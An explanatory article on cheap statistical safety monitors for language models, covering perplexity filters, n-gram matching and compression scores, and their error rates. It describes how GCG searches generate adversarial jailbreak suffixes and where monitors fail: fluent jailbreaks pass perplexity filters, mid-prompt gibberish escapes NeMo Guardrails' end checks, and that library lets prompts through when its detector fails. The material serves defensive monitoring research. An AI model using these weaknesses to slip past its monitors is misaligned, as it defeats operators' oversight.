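# Cheap statistical baselines as safety monitors for large language models

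## What the statistics measure and how their errors are counted

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a given text will continue. The companies that run these models and the researchers who test them rely on monitors, which are procedures that examine a model's inputs, outputs or training data and flag items for closer review. Some monitors are large models themselves, while others are simple statistics that count, match or compress text and take little computation to run. These simple statistics have four main uses in AI safety.

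The best-known use of these statistics is to detect adversarial suffixes. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to such a request to make the model answer it anyway. These strings often look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect.

Statistics also help find benchmark contamination. A benchmark is a set of test questions for measuring what a model can do, and it is contaminated if those questions, or close equivalents, were in the model's training data. A high score may then reflect recall instead of ability, so researchers search the training data for text that also appears in the benchmark.

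Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including private or copyrighted ones. A monitor can also check for this memorised text before users see a model's output.

The last job is detecting distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it now receives. A model that passed its safety tests on short English questions may behave differently when users start pasting in long code files.

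### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" are likely to be followed by "blue" or "clear" but not by "refrigerator".

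To score a text that already exists, one runs the model over it and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks with every added token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it,

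perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

In words, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is high for improbable text and low for predictable text.

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the product of the probabilities is 1/1024. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, which total 10 bits, or 2.5 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7, so predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking one of 5.7 equally likely options. Natural logarithms give the same perplexity if exp replaces the power of 2. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three colour words. On the text "red red red red blue", a model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, while a model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8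 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89.

As that example shows, perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The models' perplexities on the same test articles were 962, 170 and 109. They add that two models' perplexities are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. Each model therefore needs its own perplexity threshold.

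Perplexity is also an average, so a short burst of gibberish at the end of a long, fluent prompt barely changes it. Some filters therefore use windowed perplexity, which is computed over short stretches of the text, and keep the highest value.

### Probability as compressed size

Compressing the text in the worked example with that model would produce a file of very nearly 10 bits. The ideal code length for anything with probability p is −log₂ p bits, and a technique called arithmetic coding comes close to it.

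Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The encoder divides this interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the example, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, then 1/1024. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies the final interval, which takes about ten binary digits for a width of 1/1024. A decoder with the same model can recover the text by retracing these steps. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than two bits for the whole text, however long it is.

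Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows. If the compressor needs L bits for a text, the text is treated as having probability 2 to the power −L. Even gzip, the ordinary file-compression program, implies a probability for every text. Perplexity and compressed size therefore both measure how predictable a text is.

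A language model predicts text using what it learned in training, whereas a general-purpose compressor such as gzip or zlib has no training. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) explains that most popular compressors search the earlier part of the same file for strings that occur again and replace each repeat with a short pointer. gzip usually searches the previous 32 kilobytes. A text therefore compresses well under gzip if it repeats itself, but has a low perplexity under a language model if it resembles what the model has already learned. For example, a new but ordinary English sentence is easy for the model to predict and hard for gzip to compress, though gzip can easily compress a nonsense word repeated fifty times.

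Large language models compress text much more than gzip does. Delétang and colleagues cut a gigabyte of Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. gzip reduced the text to 48.1% of its original size. Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), reduced it to 8.9%, and Chinchilla, which is ten times larger, reduced it to 8.3%. These figures exclude the size of the models. With Llama 2's parameters included, the compressed gigabyte would take up about fourteen gigabytes.

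gzip does worse still on short texts, where there is little to repeat. In Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, gzip left 78.5% of the size of a collection of short news items, against 24.8% for a small language model. Another standard compressor, lzma, made the items 7% larger, because its fixed overhead exceeded anything it saved. Many prompts are no longer than a news item, so the compressed size of a single prompt is a noisy measurement.

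A better compressor is not necessarily a better monitor. The same experiments sorted texts into topics using normalised compression distance, which measures how much two texts shrink when compressed together. The small language model compressed far better than gzip on every collection, but it sorted more accurately than gzip on one collection, about equally well on another, and worse on a third.

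### Two uses of n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. "The water of" is a 3-gram of words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people also use the term for a small language model built by counting such sequences. Discussions of monitoring need to distinguish the two meanings.

Matching measures n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a reference, such as a set of test questions or a collection of protected books. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the reference is "the cat sat on a mat", two of the text's four 3-grams ("the cat sat" and "cat sat on") are in the reference, so the overlap is 50%. Substituting a single word can break up to n matches, so long n-grams are easy to disrupt. Short ones survive editing better, but they also turn up by chance in unrelated texts.

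Counting how often each word follows each other word in a body of text gives estimates of the probability of each next word. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "am" occurs twice and "Sam" follows it once, so the estimated probability of "Sam" after "am" is 1/2. A table of such estimates is a complete language model and can be used to calculate perplexities without a neural network.

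Such a model depends on its counts, and most of them are zero. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words drawn from a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different word pairs, nearly all of which never occur in the works. If one of these missing pairs appears in a new text, the model gives the text a probability of zero and its perplexity is undefined, so practitioners "smooth" the table by moving a little probability to the missing pairs. The counts also depend on the source text. Jurafsky and Martin compared sentences generated from counts of Shakespeare with sentences generated from counts of the *Wall Street Journal* and found little overlap even in small phrases. They call statistical models "pretty useless" as predictors when training and test texts differ that much. This weakness is useful for detecting distribution shift, because if perplexity jumps under a model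 built from last month's inputs, this month's inputs are probably different.

### What each statistic needs and assumes

The statistics differ in what a user must have at hand before running them.

| Statistic | What it needs | Work for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A language model's next-token probabilities | One pass of the model over the text, with no new text to generate |
| N-gram overlap | A reference text | Look-ups in an index that the user builds once |
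| N-gram frequency model | Counts from a sample of text | One look-up per token |
| Compression score | Neither a model nor a reference | One call to a compressor on an ordinary processor |

Perplexity takes the most computation of the four, though it takes less if a small model does the scoring or if the monitor can reuse probabilities from a model that is already processing the prompt. Some commercial services do not return those probabilities, so their customers have to score the text with a different model. Each n-gram look-up takes little computation, even in a very large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin describe an index called infini-gram that handles n-grams of any length over 5 trillion tokens. Getting the reference text is usually harder, because most people who want to search a model's training data do not have it.

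Each method also rests on an assumption about what bad items look like. A perplexity filter for adversarial suffixes assumes that the attack is improbable text, because a search with no constraint on its output typically ends in gibberish, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) explain in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. N-gram matching assumes word-for-word or nearly word-for-word copying. Checks for memorised text assume that the text is unusually predictable, as do membership scores, which are used to judge whether a text was in the training data. Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples (for a language model, the loss is the logarithm of perplexity), so a very simple membership test, the loss test, treats low loss as evidence that an example was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership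 Inference Attacks From First Principles*, credit this test to Yeom and colleagues.

Whether a perplexity value is suspicious depends on the threat: a high value is a warning sign of an adversarial suffix, while memorisation is associated with a low one. None of these assumptions concerns meaning. A semantic jailbreak, which uses ordinary fluent language such as a role-play to get a model to answer a forbidden request, can be highly probable text. A test question translated into another language shares few n-grams with the original. The letters of the alphabet in order are highly predictable whether or not a model has memorised any particular document.

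### Counting errors

A monitor turns a statistic into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator usually starts with a false-positive budget, the share of harmless items they are willing to flag. They then score a sample of harmless items and choose the value that only this share exceeds. With a budget of 1% and a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts, ten prompts score above the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets out this procedure formally.

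Suppose a monitor then receives 100 attacks and 900 harmless prompts, and flags 80 of the attacks and 45 of the harmless prompts.

- The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad: 80 of 125, or 64%.
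- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

Precision and F1 depend on how common the bad items are. In this example one prompt in ten is an attack, but attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report a detector that ranks cases well but has a precision of 0.076 when attackers hit 2% of sessions, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

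AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold or on how common attacks are. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random bad item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors, and researchers report it often.

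The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a poor guide to deployment because it covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates at which nobody would run a monitor. Carlini and colleagues note that performance at false-positive rates above 50% has no practical use, yet it makes up more than half of the AUROC of the simple loss test. On an image classifier, that test was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of training-set members and non-members, but it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

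A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be useless. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the remaining 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but an operator who accepts false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts must set the threshold above every attack's score and so catches none. Raising that limit to 7% would let the operator catch them all.

In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks when few false positives were allowed. One detector, MTK, reads a model's internal activity and was run on the Llama 2 chat model. For one family of adversarial-suffix attacks, its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Over twelve families of attack, the highest average AUROC for any detector that reads internal activity was 0.962, but with the false-positive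 rate capped at 1%, none of these detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

AUROC can also understate a monitor's usefulness. On Llama 2, windowed perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574 in the same tests, barely better than guessing, while MTK had 0.935. Yet with a 1% budget, windowed perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. Windowed perplexity missed most of the fluent attacks, which lowered its AUROC, but it caught every prompt in the suffix family just mentioned. A monitor that reliably catches a narrow range of attacks can be worth having, but an average over all attacks and thresholds hides this. It is more useful to report the true-positive rate for each kind of attack at a stated, low false-positive rate.

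A stated false-positive rate holds only for the kind of traffic it was measured on. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Windowed perplexity flagged between 12.2% and 17.4% of those prompts, depending on the model. The calibration sample had only 200 prompts, but they estimate that chance alone would seldom push the rate above about 9%.

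## Screening prompts with perplexity

Perplexity filters for prompts appeared in 2023 in response to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm by Zou and colleagues that finds adversarial suffixes automatically. An attacker could run GCG on a freely available model and use the resulting suffix against commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. The suffixes looked so unlike ordinary writing that researchers soon tried computing the perplexity of every incoming prompt and blocking those that scored too high.

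### Why automated search produces gibberish

GCG starts with a harmful request followed by a placeholder suffix, by default twenty exclamation marks separated by spaces. It tries to make the model begin its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here's", because a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output, to shortlist promising token swaps at every position in the suffix. It then tries a random selection of these swaps and keeps the best. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the search ran for 500 steps on a 20-token suffix.

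This procedure does not select for readable text. Only a tiny fraction of possible 20-token strings are grammatical English, so the swap that most helps the attack rarely fits the words around it. After a few hundred swaps, little ordinary language remains. One published suffix contains the run "similarlyNow write oppositeley", along with stray brackets and asterisks. A language model gives most of these tokens a low probability, which raises the perplexity of the prompt.

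*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) shows that the search raises perplexity. Some of the paper's prompts still ended in the starting row of exclamation marks, and these had perplexities below 18 because a model easily predicts that a repeated character will repeat again. The prompts in which the search had replaced the exclamation marks all had perplexities above 200, and nearly 90% of these were above 1,000.

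### Building the filter

The operator first chooses a model to score prompts. Jain and colleagues used each chat model to score the prompts sent to it, which suits a company that runs the model and can read its probabilities. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. With a separate scoring model, the threshold stays valid when the operator replaces the chat model.

The next choice is whether to score the whole prompt at once or in windows. Suppose a request in ordinary text has an average negative log-probability of 3 per token (a perplexity of about 20), and the 20-token suffix after it has an average of 8 (a perplexity of about 2,980). The perplexity of the whole prompt then depends heavily on the length of the request.

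| Length of the request before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity in a 10-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | about 245 | about 2,980 |
| 100 tokens | about 46 | about 2,980 |
| 1,000 tokens | about 22 | about 2,980 |

A whole-prompt filter would probably detect the suffix after a one-sentence request and miss it after a long document. A windowed filter would detect it in all three cases, as long as at least one window falls entirely inside the suffix. Shorter windows make this more likely, but they also make the filter sensitive to any odd word or number in a harmless prompt. Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens.

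The operator then sets the threshold, usually by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. Jain and colleagues instead set it at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any window in those requests. Their filter therefore lets every plain AdvBench request through and relies on the model to refuse it. This rule does not control how many ordinary prompts the filter flags, because AdvBench requests are mostly single sentences in correct English, while real users write in many other ways. The threshold also depends on one extreme request, so a single odd entry could raise it.

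Finally, the operator must decide what to do with a flagged prompt. Refusing to answer is the simplest response and the harshest on users whose prompts the filter flags by mistake. Jain and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the prompt before the chat model receives it. Paraphrasing usually keeps the request and drops the suffix. On the chat model Vicuna, it cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, another chat model, it cut the rate from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% with no suffix. But paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%, so Jain and colleagues thought it most realistic to combine paraphrasing with a detector. If the system paraphrases only flagged prompts, a user whose prompt is flagged by mistake gets a slightly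 worse answer instead of a refusal. An operator can also pass flagged prompts to a guard model, or use repeated flags to identify malicious users.

### The first results on suffix attacks

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. They measured how many prompts with GCG suffixes the filters let through and how many ordinary prompts they flagged. The ordinary prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions for comparing chatbots.

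| Model | Attack success rate with no filter | Suffix prompts that pass (whole-prompt / windowed) | Ordinary prompts flagged (whole-prompt / windowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 15% |
| Falcon | 70% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 4% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 16% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 2% |
| MPT | 12% | 0% / 0% | 8% / 7% |

The filters stopped practically every suffix. They also flagged ordinary prompts, on average 6.3% of them with the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% with the windowed one. Jain and colleagues called losing one harmless query in ten untenable, and suggested that perplexity is more useful as part of a larger system.

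The same threshold rule produced false-positive rates from 2% to 16% depending on the model, so an operator who copies the rule cannot predict the rate. The rate also depends on the prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that it can be much higher on real chatbot traffic than on a curated set of instructions.

The detection rates also came from conditions that favoured the filter. All the attacks used one algorithm, and the attacker did not account for the filter. The suffixes followed short requests, so they sharply raised even the average perplexity of the whole prompt. These results do not show that a whole-prompt filter would catch the same suffix at the end of a long pasted report.

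### Ordinary prompts that look like attacks

Alon and Kamfonas examined false alarms on a much larger and more varied collection of prompts. They ran GCG on 67 harmful requests, which produced 1,407 prompts in 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension passages with questions, and requests about Python code. About two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single set of instructions, so the mix was broad but not representative of real traffic.

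Ordinary prompts in correct English generally scored low. High scores came mainly from single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, so no threshold on perplexity alone could catch the attacks without also blocking some ordinary prompts.

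Short prompts score high partly because perplexity is an average over tokens, so one very improbable token raises the score of a three-token prompt far more than that of a 200-token prompt. The first words of any text are also hard to predict, because the model has little or no context for them, and they make up most of a short prompt. Alon and Kamfonas could not obtain a perplexity for some one-word messages, such as "yes", "continue" and "389", because a single token has no earlier token to predict it from. Such messages make sense as replies, and a filter would have that context if it scored them together with the previous messages.

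Length therefore helps to separate the two groups. A suffix attack consists of a complete request plus a long suffix, so it cannot be very short. A four-token prompt with a perplexity of 5,000 is probably a typing error or a fragment of code, while a 60-token prompt with the same perplexity is much more suspicious. Alon and Kamfonas trained LightGBM, which learns a series of yes-or-no splits from labelled examples, on perplexity and length, and compared the resulting classifier with a single perplexity threshold.

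They measured performance by F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The F2 score weights recall more heavily than precision, so a monitor with 64% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 71% and an F2 of 76%. The best single perplexity threshold was 997. On the test prompts, a threshold of 1,000 had an F2 of 87.2%, and a threshold of 400 had an F2 of 83.3%. The classifier had an F2 of 94.2%, or 99.1% when human-written jailbreaks were excluded from the test set.

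The classifier caught 355 of the 359 generated attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which are fluent English and have perplexities like those of ordinary text. Considering length as well does not help, because they also resemble many ordinary prompts in length. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports the same result for a detector with a ten-token window, which flagged none of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts at any of five thresholds.

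The table in which Alon and Kamfonas break down these results covers only attack prompts, so it gives no false-positive rate on ordinary ones. That rate can be estimated from the F2 scores, because F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + A), where C is the number of attacks caught, M the number missed, and A the number of false alarms. With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed, an F2 of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among the roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set. The same calculation for the threshold of 1,000 gives a false-positive rate below 1%.

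That is far lower than the 6 to 9% that Jain and colleagues found in tests with different models, prompts and threshold rules. Alon and Kamfonas still concluded that false positives were a significant problem for a simple perplexity threshold. Attacks made up less than 1% of their collection, and when attacks are that rare, even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each attack caught.

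### How rare attacks reduce precision

In tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter wrongly flagged an average of 8.9% of normal prompts. At that rate, a service that received a million prompts, 1,000 of them with an adversarial suffix, would get about 89,000 false alarms. Even if the filter caught every attack, only 1,000 of the roughly 90,000 flagged prompts would be attacks, a precision of about 1.1%.

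In general, if attacks are a share π of all prompts,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. In the example π is 0.001 and the TPR is already 1, so better detection cannot help and only a lower false-positive rate can raise precision. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Setting a threshold for that rate takes a large sample of harmless prompts. In a sample of 1,000, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to one prompt, and the threshold would depend on whichever prompt happened to score highest.

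Precision improves when attacks are more common. If they made up 5% of traffic, it would be about 37% with the same two error rates. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a typical range of 3 to 10% for toxic and unsafe inputs in logs of real conversations. But that range covers all kinds of harmful messages, most of which a perplexity filter would not be expected to flag. The share with machine-made suffixes is presumably much smaller.

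Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with flagged prompts. If the service refuses them, it turns away 89 harmless users for every attacker. If staff review them at one minute each, the work takes about 1,500 hours. If a second, more accurate model checks them, the operator avoids running that model on the other 910,000 prompts.

### Perplexity checks in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

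At least one current product, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, includes perplexity checks. Developers use this software library to add safety checks to applications built on language models. Its documentation page, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes two perplexity checks that developers can switch on. Both use gpt2-large, a larger version of GPT-2, to score prompts.

One check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt separately and treats the prompt as an attack if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It applies only to prompts of more than 20 words, which excludes the very short messages that a simple threshold handled poorly. Scoring the ends separately also prevents a long request from masking the suffix by lowering the average perplexity. However, the check may miss gibberish in the middle of a long prompt, which can fall outside both scored parts.

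NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts generated with GCG. The documented detection rate of 49 out of 50 follows from that choice and does not measure detection of new attacks. The false-positive rate of 0.04% on NVIDIA's collection of harmless prompts is more informative. In the example of a million prompts, a filter with these two rates would catch 980 attacks and raise about 400 false alarms, for a precision of about 71%. However, the check is meant only for English, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on code and on text in other languages, so a coding assistant could not rely on the 0.04% figure.

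The other check flags long, fluent prompts. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. A prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged, while one of length 200 with a perplexity of 2,000 scores 0.1 and is not. The check suits the elaborate role-play instructions that people write by hand and that ordinary perplexity filters miss.

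Its accuracy is much lower. The threshold is the mean score of a collection of known jailbreaks, but a few very high scores pull that mean well above the median of 47.32, so most of the jailbreaks score below the threshold. The check detects 31.19% of them, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. If 1,000 prompts in a million were jailbreaks of this kind, fewer than one in 200 flagged prompts would be a jailbreak. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives, it found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering, where users have little reason to write long instructions.

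NVIDIA's documentation also gives average running times for ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, with the checks running in a separate container, as NVIDIA recommends for production. The average was 115 milliseconds on a GPU and 2,057 milliseconds on a CPU. For an operator without a spare GPU, a perplexity check would therefore add a noticeable delay to a chat.

If the library cannot reach the detector or receives an error from it, the library logs the failure and lets the prompt through without notifying the application. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to monitor the detector and to combine it with checks that do not depend on an external service.

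### Suffixes that read more smoothly

Newer methods than GCG also generate suffixes automatically, but their prompts can have the same overall perplexity as harmless ones. AutoDAN builds a suffix one token at a time and selects each token both for its effect on the model and for its probability as text. AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write the suffixes.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested perplexity filters on 1,012 suffix attacks from five methods, including 200 from GCG. They selected 1,012 harmless prompts whose whole-prompt perplexities matched those of attacks from three of the more fluent methods. On six open chat models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The matching allows a fair test of whether measuring perplexity over windows of the prompt adds anything, but it also guarantees a whole-prompt result near 0.5, so these figures do not measure how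 a whole-prompt filter would perform on normal traffic.

Using windows improved detection somewhat. The AUROC of the best windowed filter ranged from 0.77 to 0.91 across the six models, so many of these suffixes still contain short improbable stretches even when the whole prompt looks normal. The best F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, but flagging every prompt in a set that is half attacks already gives an F1 of 0.67.

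Of the window sizes tested, one token worked best on two models, ten tokens on three and fifteen on one. Windows of twenty tokens consistently did worse because they mixed the suffix with too much of the harmless text before it. An operator who changes the scoring model may therefore need to choose a new window as well as a new threshold.

The windowed filters were also poor at locating the suffix. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, between 34% and 45% of the prompts they flagged were harmless, depending on the window size. Only 17% to 46% of the flagged prompts were attacks in which every alarm fell inside the suffix. In many of the other attacks, the flagged window began in the user's request and ended in the suffix. A system that deleted the flagged window would often remove part of the request and leave part of the suffix.

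Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose replacing the window with a running total, a method called CUSUM that engineers have used since the 1950s to detect lasting changes in a process. Their detector measures the model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy, the average negative log-probability of the next token under the model's own predictions. It subtracts a baseline taken from the system prompt, scales the result and adds it to the total, which cannot fall below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If each token of a suffix adds half a unit, the total reaches 10 after twenty tokens, whereas an isolated odd word raises it briefly before ordinary text brings it back down.

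On Llama 2, this detector had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter. On the other models, its lead ranged from almost nothing to 0.06. Most of the gain came from the running total rather than the switch to entropy, since a running total of negative log-probabilities had an F1 of 0.87 on Llama 2.

The running total lost its advantage when the attacks were unfamiliar. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the thresholds with one attack method left out, then tested the detectors on that method. The average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the running total and 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. The scores are low partly because each left-out method supplied far fewer prompts than the harmless set. Even so, an operator who chooses the running total for its higher F1 should not expect that lead to hold against the next method of generating suffixes.

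## Screening text with compressors and tokenisers

A perplexity filter has to run a language model on every prompt, which took about two seconds on an ordinary processor in NVIDIA's measurements. Compressors and tokenisers can estimate how predictable a text is with less computation. Nearly every computer already has gzip or its close relative zlib. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, already runs on every prompt because the model takes tokens as input.

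### Three scores from one compressor

gzip and zlib share a compression method, which replaces repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies. In "the cat sat on the mat, the cat sat on the rug", the compressor can replace the second "the cat sat on the " with an instruction to go back 24 characters and copy 19. It then assigns short codes to the most frequent symbols and longer codes to rare ones.

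The simplest score is the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size. It is low for repetitive text and can be computed from the text alone. However, it misses some kinds of gibberish, such as text encoded with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "the" becomes "wkh" wherever it occurs. Every repeat in the original is still a repeat in the encoded text, so gzip compresses the two versions to almost the same size.

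A reference text solves this problem. Let C(x) be the compressed size of x in bytes. The operator compresses a reference text B, compresses it again with the sample x appended, and takes the difference:

extra bytes = C(Bx) − C(B).

The difference is small if x shares many strings with B. If B is ordinary English, a new English sentence takes fewer extra bytes than the same sentence in cipher, because B contains "the" many times and "wkh" probably never. *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with news items. After one about a flying microrobot, gzip needs fewer extra bytes for another about a tiny flying robot than for one about a swimmer's gold medal. To classify a text, the operator keeps one reference for each category and chooses the category whose reference gives the fewest extra bytes.

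Making the reference very long doesn't help, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) call this the method's major drawback in *Less is More*, an earlier version of the same work. Their collection of short news items has on average 30,000 training items per topic, each about 236 characters long. If the operator joined all the items on a topic into one reference, gzip could use only about the last 139.

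Normalised compression distance (NCD) avoids the long reference by comparing two texts at a time:

NCD = (J − S) / L.

Here J is the compressed size of the two texts joined, and S and L are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed sizes. Suppose two texts compress to 120 and 150 bytes separately, and to 190 bytes when joined. The distance is (190 − 120) / 150, or about 0.47. If the texts shared nothing, the joined file would compress to about 270 bytes and the distance would be about 1. Two identical texts would have a distance close to 0.

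A nearest-neighbour classifier uses these distances to label a new text. It measures the distance from the text to every labelled example, finds the k closest, and chooses the most common label among them. A monitor could do this with examples labelled "attack" and "harmless".

Researchers also use compressed size to adjust membership scores, to correct likelihoods when looking for unfamiliar inputs, and to define memorisation.

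### Sorting texts by topic

Most of the evidence on compressors as text classifiers comes from sorting texts by topic. Jiang and colleagues compared a method combining gzip with nearest neighbours to trained classifiers, including BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters. On a collection of news items in four topics, the gzip method was right 93.7% of the time and BERT 94.4%. A classifier that used only the length of each text was right 27.5% of the time, so length alone does not explain gzip's accuracy. The gzip method also did better than BERT on all five collections that were unlike BERT's training data, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili. A method that needs no training and can handle unfamiliar text would be useful for monitoring.

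But *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) showed that the evaluation overstated gzip's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues mostly used the two nearest neighbours, which often have different labels. In such a tie, they counted the answer as correct if either label was right. A deployed classifier has to choose one label without knowing the answer, so Opitz recalculated the accuracy with ties broken at random.

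| Collection | gzip, lenient scoring | gzip, random tie-breaking | BERT | Trained word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 68.5% | 56.3% | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| Average of seven collections | 82.0% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 87.8% |

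gzip's lead over BERT disappears on all three African-language collections. On a fourth of the unfamiliar collections, short Filipino texts about dengue, the training and test data appeared to be identical, so Opitz left it out of the averages. The last column of the table is a simple linear classifier that learns a weight for each word. It nearly matches BERT and clearly beats gzip, which makes it the better baseline for anyone who has labelled examples.

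Nearest neighbours with gzip is also fairly slow, because the compressor has to run once for every pair of texts. Opitz timed it on a laptop with 1,400 labelled examples and 70,000 test texts, and it took nearly 16 hours, or about 0.8 seconds per text. A distance based on the share of words two texts have in common took just over five minutes and was more accurate.

Keeping one reference per category is much faster. For their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues tested this approach on the four-topic news collection, using all 120,000 training items. Their best version took 1.2 milliseconds per text and classified 90.6% of texts correctly, compared with 92.7% for the best conventional classifier.

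Experiments by Hurwitz and colleagues in 2024 showed that switching to a stronger compressor may not help. The language models GPT-2 and OPT both sorted short news items better than gzip but encyclopaedia entries worse, although each compressed the two collections about equally well. lzma sorted the short texts about as well as gzip, even though it made them larger.

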